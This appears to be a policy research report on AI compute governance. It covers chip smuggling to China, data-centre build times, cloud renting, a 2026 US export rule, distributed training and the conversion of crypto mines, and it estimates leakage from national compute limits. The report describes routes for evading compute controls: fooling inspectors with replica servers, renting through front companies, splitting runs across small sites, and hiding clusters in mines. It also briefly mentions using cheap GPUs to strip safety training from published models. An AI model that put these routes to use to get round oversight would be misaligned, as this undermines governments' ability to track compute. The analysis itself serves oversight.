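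Chinese buyers pay resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. For those who can find a seller, the ban therefore works roughly like a tax of 50% to 100%. By contrast, miners who exported machines in 2021 faced only freight charges and downtime.

### The main smuggling cases

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The larger concerns Super Micro, a Californian server maker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and a manager in the Taiwan office had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, with false papers that named that company as the final user. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Southeast Asia, where a logistics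 firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in the case.

To get through an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and a later inspection by the Commerce Department, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of replica servers that did not work. Security cameras filmed Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, and another man using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. This is a problem for proposals that rely on visits, because an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels might well have approved the warehouse, although the replicas could not have responded to a ping-based location check.

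AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant.

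The other large case is Megaspeed, the Singaporean buyer that Nvidia put on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. It is unknown where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. The remaining cases are much smaller. Based on a plea deal, Hao Global's 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, and a firm called Janford Realtor allegedly diverted 400 older A100s.

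If the list is representative, a few companies that looked like ordinary cloud businesses moved most of the chips, and hundreds of small traders moved the rest. That would make enforcement easier, since a government can closely watch a few dozen large buyers. But large cases are more likely to be discovered, so the list probably exaggerates their share.

### Building data centres abroad

An owner who can legally move chips still needs a data centre to put them in. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow the construction of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Contractors began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, by June 2025. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu site took about 550 days.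 Epoch AI allows three months for installing servers in a finished building.

By August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves, and had cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt, mostly for chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a hardware cost of $7 billion for Colossus, a 300-megawatt system that the American company xAI built in Memphis. That is about $23 million per megawatt, and the building, power supply and cooling for an AI site usually add $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. A megawatt of S19s was about 308 machines, which cost at most $3.7 million in 2021, plus a few hundred thousand dollars for a shed or container.

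A developer with enough money can go faster. xAI installed the first 100,000 chips at Colossus in 122 days in 2024, but it started with a disused factory and ran gas turbines on site because the grid could not supply enough power in time. Few places have a suitable empty building, and the equipment is now harder to get. Large transformers take two to three years to arrive, and makers of big gas turbines have sold most of their output until around the end of the decade. Wu gives a further three to five years for a grid connection, so a company with no site prepared could wait longer for electricity than the useful life of the chips it had moved.

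Converted mining sites are attractive because they already have a grid connection. Chinese miners also ran short of space in 2021, but they could solve the problem with containers and a substation. AI companies would have to wait for specialised buildings or push other tenants out of existing ones.

### Why power cannot replace chips

China has plenty of electricity and builds quickly, so it could compensate for weaker chips by running more of them, but only if it has enough chips. Huawei has done this within single systems such as the CloudMatrix 384. According to Tom's Hardware, that system provides about two thirds more computing power than Nvidia's GB200 rack, but it needs 384 chips instead of 72 and 559 kW instead of 145.

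Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much computing power Huawei has at Horinger in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on four buildings to estimate how much heat the site could remove, and from that calculated a maximum of 286 megawatts of IT power. The amount in use is smaller because some racks are empty and one building is not yet running. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the racks, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

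Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. The site, which now belongs to SpaceX, had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power in September 2026, 5.6 times as much as Horinger. It also gets 2.5 times as much computing out of each megawatt.

If Huawei gave Horinger as much electricity as Colossus 2 and filled it with the same mix of chips, the site would have about 450,000 H100-equivalents, 40% of Colossus 2's total. It would need about 584,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly two thirds of the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, so the chips would be harder to find than the power.

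Smuggling parts would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia either. High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production most, and Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. A Bitcoin miner with cheap enough electricity could do well with old machines, as S9 owners did in 2021, but a frontier AI developer cannot, because it needs a certain amount of computing within a few months.

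### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips abroad only needs to send its code and data there and download the finished model, and none of this passes through customs. The text for a large training run, say 15 trillion tokens at about four bytes each, is 60 terabytes and takes 13 hours to send at 10 gigabits a second. A finished model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes 13 minutes to download at the same speed.

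Until November 2026, American law generally let companies headquartered in China rent time on advanced chips owned by others, although they needed a licence to buy such chips, even through a foreign subsidiary. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, mostly from domestic chips and remote access. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.9 million were inside the country at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The counts differ in method and perhaps in date, so the gap of 900,000 is only a rough indication of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

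Most of the public detail concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he called this a breach of export rules, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Acquiring the servers would have needed a licence, but using chips in Thailand might not have, and he did not clearly separate the two in his public accusation. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported in August that an American agency was studying how Chinese companies legally rented such chips.

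Moonshot seems to have sought computing power in several places at once. In early November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia capacity at smaller cloud companies in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). Days later, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report on a contract for 32 servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers normally hold eight chips, so the contract would cover 256 chips, or about 640 H100-equivalents. That is useful for research but far too little for a frontier training run.

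Chips bought inside the United States, where buyers need no export licence, can also move this way. CBS News found that some American companies with Chinese owners bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new American rule restricts renting indirectly, through the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, counted across one data centre or several "linked" ones. The rule also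 covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or between four and five Blackwell racks. At a third of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about two and a half years to complete a training run of GPT-4's estimated size, 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A run one twentieth as large would take about six and a half weeks. The limit therefore rules out large training runs at one site but allows training smaller models or running finished ones for a modest number of users.

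Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat works on a cloud company that expects to keep buying Nvidia's chips, but it would have much less effect on an owner that had bought all the chips it wanted. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. This licence requirement makes it harder for front companies to stock data centres there.

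The rule's first effects came the week the United States announced it, when Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, as The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports. If a Blackwell chip rents for $3 an hour, $150 million would rent about 5,700 of them for a year, about 19 times the rule's limit. Moonshot probably takes the rule seriously, since it gave up such a large deal, but it may have found other capacity.

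The weak point is that a supplier has to know who the customer is. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere, and the cloud company might not look hard for the real user. American officials have tried to address this problem in licensed chip sales. Since January, they have required Chinese buyers of chips such as the H200 to check the identity of their own remote customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips (Federal Register, 2026). Banks carry out similar checks, and how well they work depends on the firms doing them.

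### Splitting a training run between sites

A developer could also stay under the limit by renting a little capacity in many places and training one model across all of them. Whether that works depends on how often the sites have to exchange data. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, and a step may take about ten seconds. For a model with 72 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, every exchange moves about 144 gigabytes. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second this takes 115 seconds, so the chips would be idle for 92% of the time.

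Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this in 2023, called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average the changes. If they do this every 100 steps and shorten the numbers to 8 bits, each exchange takes 58 seconds and the work between exchanges takes 1,000. The share of time lost is

exchange time ÷ (exchange time + working time) = 58 ÷ 1,058 ≈ 5%

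Distance matters very little, because a signal needs only about 20 milliseconds to cross 2,000 km and return.

The American start-up Prime Intellect used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. The chips were busy 83% of the time, or 96% when the run used only American sites. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on Introl's company blog, repeats a Chinese claim that a network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The figure is plausible given INTELLECT-1's 96%, but it comes without details of the model trained. Besides leaving some chips idle, the method lets copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so a run needs extra computing to reach the same quality. The extra computing grows with the number of sites.

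Covenant-72B, the model that more than 70 independent operators trained together, is the largest public run of this kind. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and this model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

That is about a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4, but eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used some 16 months earlier. The increase is nearly fivefold a year, compared with the 4.1-fold annual growth that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives for notable models since 2010. Judging by just these two runs, volunteers and small firms are keeping pace with the frontier but hardly catching up.

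Large companies can do much more distributed training because they own fast fibre between their sites. Google said it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Neither published how much efficiency it lost. These runs show that a frontier developer doesn't need all its chips in one building, but each run relied on very large sites controlled by one company.

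A rule based on the size of a site could miss a large training run split among smaller sites. Ten data centres, each with 758 H100s, could finish a run of GPT-4's estimated size in about 93 days if they lost no efficiency, or 112 days if the chips were busy 83% of the time, as INTELLECT-1's were. Each site would draw about a megawatt, well below what satellites can detect. The November rule addresses this by adding up "linked" data centres, which it defines as facilities networked to work as a unified whole. It is unclear whether that definition covers ten unrelated cloud companies that a customer has connected with its own software. Even if it does, each company would see only its own share, and none would know that the combined total was over the limit.

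A limit on each developer's total computing would be harder to evade by splitting the work, but someone would have to add up the total. Cloud companies would have to report their large customers' computing use to one authority, and if a developer used sites in several countries, those governments would have to share the reports. A mining pool adds up its members' computing every few minutes because it has to pay them, but no one in AI has a comparable reason to keep such a record unless a regulator requires it.

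### How the speeds compare

Renting is the fastest way to move AI computing. A developer with a contract can move its work in a day, faster than any miner moved a machine, although finding several thousand available chips may take weeks or months. Rented computing is also the easiest to interrupt. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, and Moonshot gave up its Indonesian deal within a week of an announcement. China's government could not have stopped its miners so easily once they had moved their machines to Texas or Kazakhstan.

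Smuggled chips arrive in weeks and are almost impossible to recover, but smuggling has been a slow way to move large quantities. By Epoch AI's central estimate, two years of smuggling brought China 3% of the world's AI computing, while the Bitcoin network recovered from a 45% loss of hashrate in under nine months. Much of the difference is due to the law, since China allowed miners to export their machines and other countries welcomed them. An AI company that had permission to leave a country with its chips could ship them as fast as the miners shipped their machines, but would probably wait longer for somewhere to install them.

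Building new data centres is the slowest way to move AI computing to another country. It takes one and a half to two years where power is available and several years longer where it is not. Mining's recovery relied on sites already under construction and machines that other miners had switched off. AI has some spare capacity too, but nobody leaves racks worth $3 million idle for long, so companies facing a sudden ban would find little of it abroad. If a ban were announced two years ahead, they could have new buildings ready when it began.

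## New uses for old chips and old mining sites

An owner can also get round a rule without relocating, either by putting the same chips to a use the rule doesn't cover or by replacing the chips at the same site. Cryptocurrency provides evidence on both. In September 2022, Ethereum's miners lost their income overnight and had to find other uses for millions of graphics cards. More recently, Bitcoin miners have been turning their sites into AI data centres.

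### The night Ethereum stopped mining

Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022 and switched to a system called proof of stake. People who want to add blocks now deposit 32 of Ethereum's coins, and the software picks among them at random, so an ordinary computer is enough to take part. Neumueller estimates in *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin* that Ethereum used 2.44 gigawatts of power worldwide the day before the switch and about 224 kilowatts after it.

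Because the switch happened at an exact time, George and colleagues could study it with a regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump in a series at a known moment. They took American electricity use for every hour from 2021 to 2023 and removed what the weather, the month, the weekday, the hour and public holidays could predict. They then fitted one straight line to the remainder before the switch and another after it:

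effect of the switch = level of the "after" line at the switch − level of the "before" line at the switch

With a window of 30 days on each side, the estimated fall was 16.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) per hour, or 3.2% of American consumption. The estimate shrank as the window widened, to 6.8 GWh per hour with 365 days on each side.

Both figures are too large to be the effect of Ethereum mining. One GWh per hour is one gigawatt, so even the smaller figure is nearly three times what Neumueller estimates Ethereum miners worldwide were using. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) estimates a worldwide peak of 3.3 gigawatts in May 2022, with a range from 2.3 to 4.6, based on the network's hashrate, the measured efficiency of more than 500 cards and machines, and losses in power supplies, cooling and the grid. Of the four estimates that Neumueller compares, three agree within 3%. The fourth, from the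 website Digiconomist, is equivalent to 8.9 gigawatts, still only about half of 16.6. If 40% of Ethereum mining was in the United States, roughly the American share of Ethereum's network computers after the switch, the true fall was about one gigawatt, or 0.2% of consumption.

The season probably explains most of the rest. Americans turn off their air conditioning in September, and a record heatwave in the western states had ended only days before the switch. George and colleagues adjusted for temperature, but they used only a national average, grouped into 5°C bands. They also found larger falls in states with more Ethereum network computers, but those are probably the more populous states, where any change in electricity use is larger.

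### Where Ethereum's computing power went

The evidence on hashrates is better. George and colleagues applied the same method to other currencies and found that five of them together gained 245 TH/s at the switch, while Ethereum lost 830 TH/s. They conclude that redeployment offset about 30% of the effect. Bitcoin's hashrate did not change, since graphics cards are useless for mining it. Neumueller cites a benchmark in which an Nvidia RTX 3090, one of the best cards of the time, would need about two weeks to mine one cent's worth of bitcoin.

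The 245 TH/s figure adds together guesses at different puzzles, some of which take a graphics card longer than others, so George and colleagues call the 30% a rough approximation. The table converts each gain into the number of Ethereum guesses the same cards could have made, using typical card speeds from 2022.

| Currency | Gain at the switch (TH/s) | Speed of a typical card, compared with Ethereum | Gain in Ethereum guesses (TH/s) |
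|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 140 | About the same | 140 |
| Ergo | 30 | About twice as fast | 15 |
| Ravencoin | 15 | About half as fast | 30 |
| Litecoin | 35 | Mined on ASICs | 0 |
| Dogecoin | 25 | Mined on ASICs | 0 |

Litecoin and Dogecoin don't belong in the sum. Miners have used ASICs for both for years, and because one machine mines both at once, adding their hashrates mostly counts the same machines twice. Without these two coins, the gain is 185 TH/s, or 22% of what Ethereum lost.

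Neumueller's count gives a larger share at first. It leaves out Litecoin and Dogecoin and includes EthereumPoW, a copy of Ethereum that some miners started so they could keep mining. The combined hashrate of four substitute currencies rose from 77 TH/s a week before the switch to 464 TH/s on the day, a gain equal to 43% of Ethereum's 906 TH/s. Counting only half of Ergo's hashrate lowers that to about 34%. But by 4 March 2023 the four had only 197 TH/s, and the gain had fallen from 43% to 13%.

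George and colleagues consider their 30% a lower bound, because some owners would take longer to find a new use for their cards. But mining these currencies soon became less profitable. Like Bitcoin, they pay out a roughly fixed number of coins a day, so the newcomers had to share an income that had previously gone to a few miners. Neumueller shows that a million guesses a second at Ethereum Classic's puzzle earned nearly 1.4 cents a day before the switch and little more than 0.2 cents by the end of the month, partly because the coin's price fell. By McDonald's benchmarks, a typical card in 2022 made 0.48 million guesses a second per watt, so a million guesses a second used 0.05 kWh a day. The break-even electricity price therefore fell from about 28 cents per kWh to about 4, and most people mining at home would have lost money.

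The remaining uses thus absorbed displaced computing power only to the extent that they could pay for it. After China's ban, by contrast, each miner who left raised the earnings of the others.

### What became of the graphics cards

If a typical card made 40 to 60 million guesses a second, Ethereum's 906 TH/s (trillion guesses a second) came from 15 to 23 million cards. Nobody kept track of them. Neumueller reports that enough appeared on the second-hand market to hurt the companies that make new cards, but says that anything more specific would be speculation.

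Most of the cards were poor AI hardware. In November 2021, McDonald found, 45% of the cards running HiveOS, a popular program for managing mining computers, came from AMD. The most common AMD model was the RX 580, a 2017 design with no circuits for AI. Nvidia's RTX 3070, which made up 17% of the Nvidia cards, has such circuits. Twelve RTX 3070s match one H100 in peak arithmetic speed and have 96 gigabytes of memory between them, against the H100's 80. But the cheap cables in a mining computer carry only about 1 gigabyte a second to each card, while an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. A model too big for one card's 8 gigabytes of memory would therefore run slowly across several cards, and training it on them would be impractical. A single card can still run a model with 8 billion weights if they are shortened to 4 bits each, generate images, or adapt a small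 model.

Professional miners did better. HIVE, a Canadian company, bought Nvidia workstation cards to mine Ethereum and later rented some of them to cloud customers. According to *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025), some miners were already renting out GPUs for research or image rendering, which helped them move into AI. CoreWeave, now one of the largest AI cloud companies, also began as a mining venture, though nearly all of its growth came from chips it bought later.

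AI companies wanted miners' sites far more than their old chips. Hut 8, another miner, spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021, according to McDonald, and the cards' hashrate implies that they drew about 4 megawatts. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (September 2026) linked Hut 8's AI data centre in Texas to a $35 billion deal between Anthropic and the cloud company Lambda.

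### Turning a mine into an AI data centre

Bitcoin ASICs cannot run AI, so converting a mine begins with removing them. Much of the building is unsuitable too. Smolaks notes that many mines have no server racks, spare cooling, batteries or generators, and that some machines stand outdoors with little more than a rain cover. A miner who loses power for an hour loses only that hour's income, whereas an AI company may lose customers or part of a training run. AI racks also need liquid cooling and heavier electrical equipment.

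The equipment also has to arrive in the right order. Philpot, in *From ASICs to GPUs*, warns miners who are used to running new machines within days that GPUs take 6 to 18 months to buy and data-centre space takes about nine months to arrange. Neither is useful until the fibre connection works. Nvidia also plans to introduce, by the end of 2027, racks that each draw more than 500 kilowatts, and Smolaks doubts that every hall under construction could support them.

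Smolaks describes a 250-megawatt AI campus that Applied Digital, a mining company, planned for CoreWeave at Ellendale, North Dakota. The company chose the site for its cheap wind power and has more than 100 megawatts of mining operations there. The first building, of 100 megawatts, was due in late 2025, and the second, of 150 megawatts, in mid-2026. The first has two separate power feeds, spare cooling equipment and racks that can draw over 300 kilowatts. It also stores 1.36 million litres of chilled water in case the power fails. If that water can warm by 10°C, it absorbs about 57 billion joules, enough to cool 100 megawatts of chips for nine and a half minutes while the chillers restart.

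These are new buildings, and such a conversion keeps little of the mine except the land, the substation and the grid connection. But a newcomer cannot get those quickly, and Philpot says large data centres are sold out until 2028 or 2029.

TheEnergyMag compared what miners could earn from a megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity in early September 2026. The last column of the table gives the mining figures recalculated at the hashprice of $19.04 that Belov reported on 6 December.

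| Use of the electricity | Revenue per MWh, early September | Revenue per MWh, 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Mining with an Antminer S21 Pro | $113 | $53 |
| Mining with an Antminer S23 Hyd | $179 | $84 |
| Leasing a powered building to an AI company | Mostly $140–200 | Fixed by the lease |
| Renting out AI chips | About $940 | Depends on the contract |

In September the newest mining machine earned about as much per MWh as a lease, but the miner had to pay for electricity, while an AI tenant often pays for its own. At the median power price of 4.5 cents per kWh, an S21 Pro earned its owner $68 per MWh after electricity in September and $8 in December. Renting out chips brings in much more, but that revenue has to cover the cost of the chips, and the owner bears the risk that they lose value or stand idle. Bitdeer had the highest revenue per MWh in this group, but its costs exceeded that revenue.

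At a lease price of $175 per MWh, a megawatt in constant use earns a miner about $1.5 million a year. The building, power supply and cooling for AI cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, so recovering that cost takes between six and a half and ten years, before interest. TheEnergyMag found that 14 companies in the sector spent $18.6 billion in a single quarter. Lenders are likely to finance only miners with a tenant that can credibly promise ten years of rent.

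Listed miners have nevertheless announced more than $70 billion of AI contracts, according to Philpot. That is $26 million for each of the roughly 2,700 megawatts that Wu counted in leases, or 17 years of rent at $1.5 million per megawatt a year. Most leases are shorter than 17 years, so the total probably includes sites that Wu left out and deals in which the miner also supplies the chips. The contracts are also promises of future payment, and some of the buildings don't exist yet.

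### The fall in Bitcoin's hashrate in 2026

The rush into AI coincided with a long decline in mining. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Bitcoin Price Today*, reports data from the analytics firm Glassnode suggesting the first annual fall in average hashrate since China's ban. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) gives the difficulty figures below for 2025 and for June and October 2026. The hashrates are calculated from those figures.

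| Date | Difficulty (trillions) | Implied hashrate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 (peak) | 155.97 | 1,116 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 124.93 | 894 |
| October 2026 | 148.36 | 1,062 |
| 14 November 2026 | 134.82 | 965 |
| 27 November 2026 | 145.09 | 1,039 |

After the 2021 ban, mining difficulty fell 45% and took 253 days to return to its earlier peak. This time it fell only 20% but was still below its peak after 374 days.

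Bitcoin's hashrate fell for two overlapping reasons. The price of bitcoin roughly halved between October 2025 and the middle of 2026, which made older machines unprofitable, and some companies removed working machines to make room for AI. TheEnergyMag estimates that listed miners lost 56 EH/s, or 15% of their hashrate, in the first half of 2026, while the whole network lost 10%. (The 23% in the article's title may refer to a different group or period.) By Philpot's figures, the network lost about 126 EH/s from its December peak to June, so listed miners account for about 44% of the fall.

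Conversion probably explains less than that, because the listed companies also switched off machines that were losing money. TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026) found that the combined hashrate of ten large miners fell only from 297 to 291 EH/s in the first quarter. Core Scientific, IREN, Cipher, TeraWulf and Keel were dismantling or repurposing their fleets, but other companies made up most of the lost hashrate. Unlisted miners may have converted some sites too, though few can borrow enough to do it on a large scale.

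The recovery is further evidence that low prices were the main cause. A machine switched off because of low revenue can restart within minutes, but a mine converted to an AI data centre won't go back to mining. Difficulty rose 19% between June and October, and the average hashrate in late October was about 13% above July's, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). Over the same period hashprice rose from the low $30s to about $41, judging by TheEnergyMag's mining revenues. Some of the growth came from new machines, which would hide part of the loss to AI. Still, most of the missing hashrate seems to have belonged to machines that were switched off until prices improved.

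### What reuse means for oversight

Ethereum's miners moved to other currencies within hours. The owner of AI chips could switch them just as fast, for example from running models for customers to training a new one. Enforcing a rule about how chips are used therefore requires continuous monitoring, while a rule about who may own them applies whatever they are used for.

Owners of flexible chips also lose less by obeying a rule. China's Bitcoin miners had no other use for their ASICs in 2021, so they had to ship, sell, hide or lose them. If a government banned only large training runs, GPU owners could rent out their chips for running models, which already accounts for most AI computing. Far more than 22% of the displaced chips would probably be reused, because that market is so much larger than mining Ergo or Ravencoin. A government worried only about new models would count that as success,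 and the owners would have less reason to smuggle their chips abroad. But they would still have the chips and could return them to training in a day.

Chips can also move into AI from unregulated uses. American export rules exempt most consumer cards, and no register shows who bought the 15 to 23 million that mined Ethereum. If they had all been RTX 3070s, their combined peak arithmetic speed would have matched that of 1.3 to 1.9 million H100s, but the real mixture was much slower. Such cards are a minor concern for frontier training because the connections between them are slow. They matter more for small jobs, such as removing the safety training from a published model.

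Reusing mining sites has a larger effect, mainly on timing. A company that takes over a site with a grid connection can open an AI data centre there in one or two years, instead of waiting three to five for power alone. The 2,700 megawatts in Wu's count could power 2.3 to 3.2 million H100-equivalents, based on the ratios of computing to power at Google's Nebraska site and Colossus 2. That is at least a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government that relies on slow construction for years of warning could have less time than it expects.

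This matters most where companies can get the chips. If their machines are as efficient as the world average was at the end of 2024, Russia's mines would draw about 3.8 gigawatts and Paraguay's about one. American export controls prevent mines in Russia from legally getting Nvidia's chips, while a foreign developer could more plausibly fill Paraguay's mines with them. Conversion also brings mining companies under export controls for the first time, because the controls cover advanced GPUs but not mining ASICs. Bitdeer, which is based in Singapore, has secured $800 million of customer commitments for an AI data centre in Malaysia. Under the rule of November 2026, new shipments of controlled chips to it would presumably need a licence.

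A working mine could hide an AI cluster better than a converted site, which is easy to see when a listed company announces it to investors. Mines draw steady power day and night, as AI clusters do, so replacing a tenth of the machines at a 10-megawatt mine with about 600 H100s would leave its electricity record unchanged. GPUs arriving at a mine would not look odd, since Philpot describes companies that openly run both kinds of machine on one site. Nobody has reported a hidden cluster at a mine. Checking for one would be cheap, because inspectors could visit all 137 mines that American officials have identified within a year.

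## What a national limit on AI computing would achieve

China banned domestic cryptocurrency mining in 2021 but let its manufacturers keep selling machines to miners abroad. Since 2022, the United States has done almost the reverse with AI, restricting sales of advanced chips to China while its own companies build data centres as fast as they can find power. Governments could also agree on international limits, but they have not done so for mining or AI. The figures from mining cover only domestic limits and need some adjustment before they can be applied to AI.

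### One country acting alone

Some of the computing that a country shuts down reappears elsewhere, so the world's total falls by

net effect = domestic cut × (1 − leakage)

If a country shut down the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips, it would remove a little under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. George and colleagues estimate leakage from China's mining ban to the United States at 31%. At that rate, 3.1 million H100-equivalents would start up abroad, and the worldwide total would fall by 6.9 million. The table shows the same calculation for other rates. Its last column uses Parshall's assumption that 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations, 50 times the estimate for GPT-4, in about five months.

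| Leakage | Basis | Reappears abroad (millions) | Net cut (millions) | Runs of 10²⁷ operations the leaked chips could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mining's rate, if allies hosting two thirds of the leaked computing join the limit | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 31% | Mining, as published | 3.1 | 6.9 | 31 |
| 44% | Mining, from separate models for each country | 4.4 | 5.6 | 44 |
| 70% | Assumed, with chips free to leave | 7.0 | 3.0 | 70 |

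If the government wants to save electricity or slow the general spread of AI, the net cut is the right measure, and at 31% leakage the policy keeps about two thirds of its effect. If the government is worried about one very capable model, the last column is the right measure. Leakage would have to stay below 1% to leave too few chips abroad for even a single run of that size. That column is a worst case, because it assumes a few developers could gather all the leaked chips. Three million chips scattered among hundreds of small cloud companies would be much less useful for training.

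### What would raise or lower the leakage

The chip market is the best reason to expect more leakage than in mining. If one country's companies had to stop buying, the price of chips would fall until foreign buyers took more or makers produced less. For a small change, leakage is

leakage = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + m)

where s is foreign buyers' share of chip sales, b is the percentage by which those buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%, and m is the percentage by which makers cut their output. With s at one half, b at 1 and m at 0.2, leakage is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 71%. If m is 1, it is 33%.

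Those values are only illustrations, but m is probably small at first. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so Nvidia could halve a price of $25,600 and still charge twice its production cost. It would therefore have little reason to cut output. Over several years, lower prices would discourage TSMC and the memory makers from building new factories, and leakage through the chip market would shrink.

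Electricity, however, would slow the recovery abroad. At the ratios of computing to power at Google's Nebraska site and Colossus 2, 10 million H100-equivalents need 8 to 12 gigawatts. Kazakhstan's grid ran short when miners wanted about 1.4 gigawatts. Buyers abroad might therefore have the chips within months but wait two years or more for somewhere to run them. AI computing would probably take longer to recover than Bitcoin's hashrate, which took under nine months, but it might recover more completely.

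The effect of customers also depends on which activity the government limits. If it limits training, users can carry on with existing models and have no reason to go elsewhere. If it limits the running of models, they will look for a foreign supplier, and remote access lets them switch in a day. George and colleagues expect AI data centres to be harder to move than mining farms in the short term, because of their cooling systems and fibre connections, but they expect companies to reassign work easily among existing facilities. They add that most rules against this kind of displacement, such as the European Union's carbon border levy, were designed for physical goods, which are easier to track.

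Other countries' rules could change the result more than anything else. The published 31% measures only leakage to the United States. If the United States had also banned mining, that leakage would have been close to zero, although some of the machines would have gone to Russia or Kazakhstan instead.

### Restricting sales of new chips

A limit on sales leaves every installed chip running, so its effect depends on how quickly new chips come to outnumber old ones. If the installed stock doubles every T months, chips from before a cut-off date make up 2^(−t/T) of the total t months later. The rest is

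share sold after the cut-off = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, chips sold in the year after the cut-off would make up 1 − 2^(−12/9), or about 60%, of all the computing power sold by the end of that year.

| Time since the cut-off | Stock doubles every 9 months | Every 12 months | Every 18 months |
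|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 29% | 21% |
| 1 year | 60% | 50% | 37% |
| 2 years | 84% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | 75% |

The calculation assumes that the stock grows as fast as sales do, which fits Li's estimate that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. It also assumes that owners retire no old chips. If they do, new chips make up a larger share of the stock. The third assumption is that no chip escapes the rule. Smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, perhaps 3% or 4% of what makers sold that year, so the error would be small if evasion stayed at that level. Evasion would probably grow if the rule covered many more buyers.

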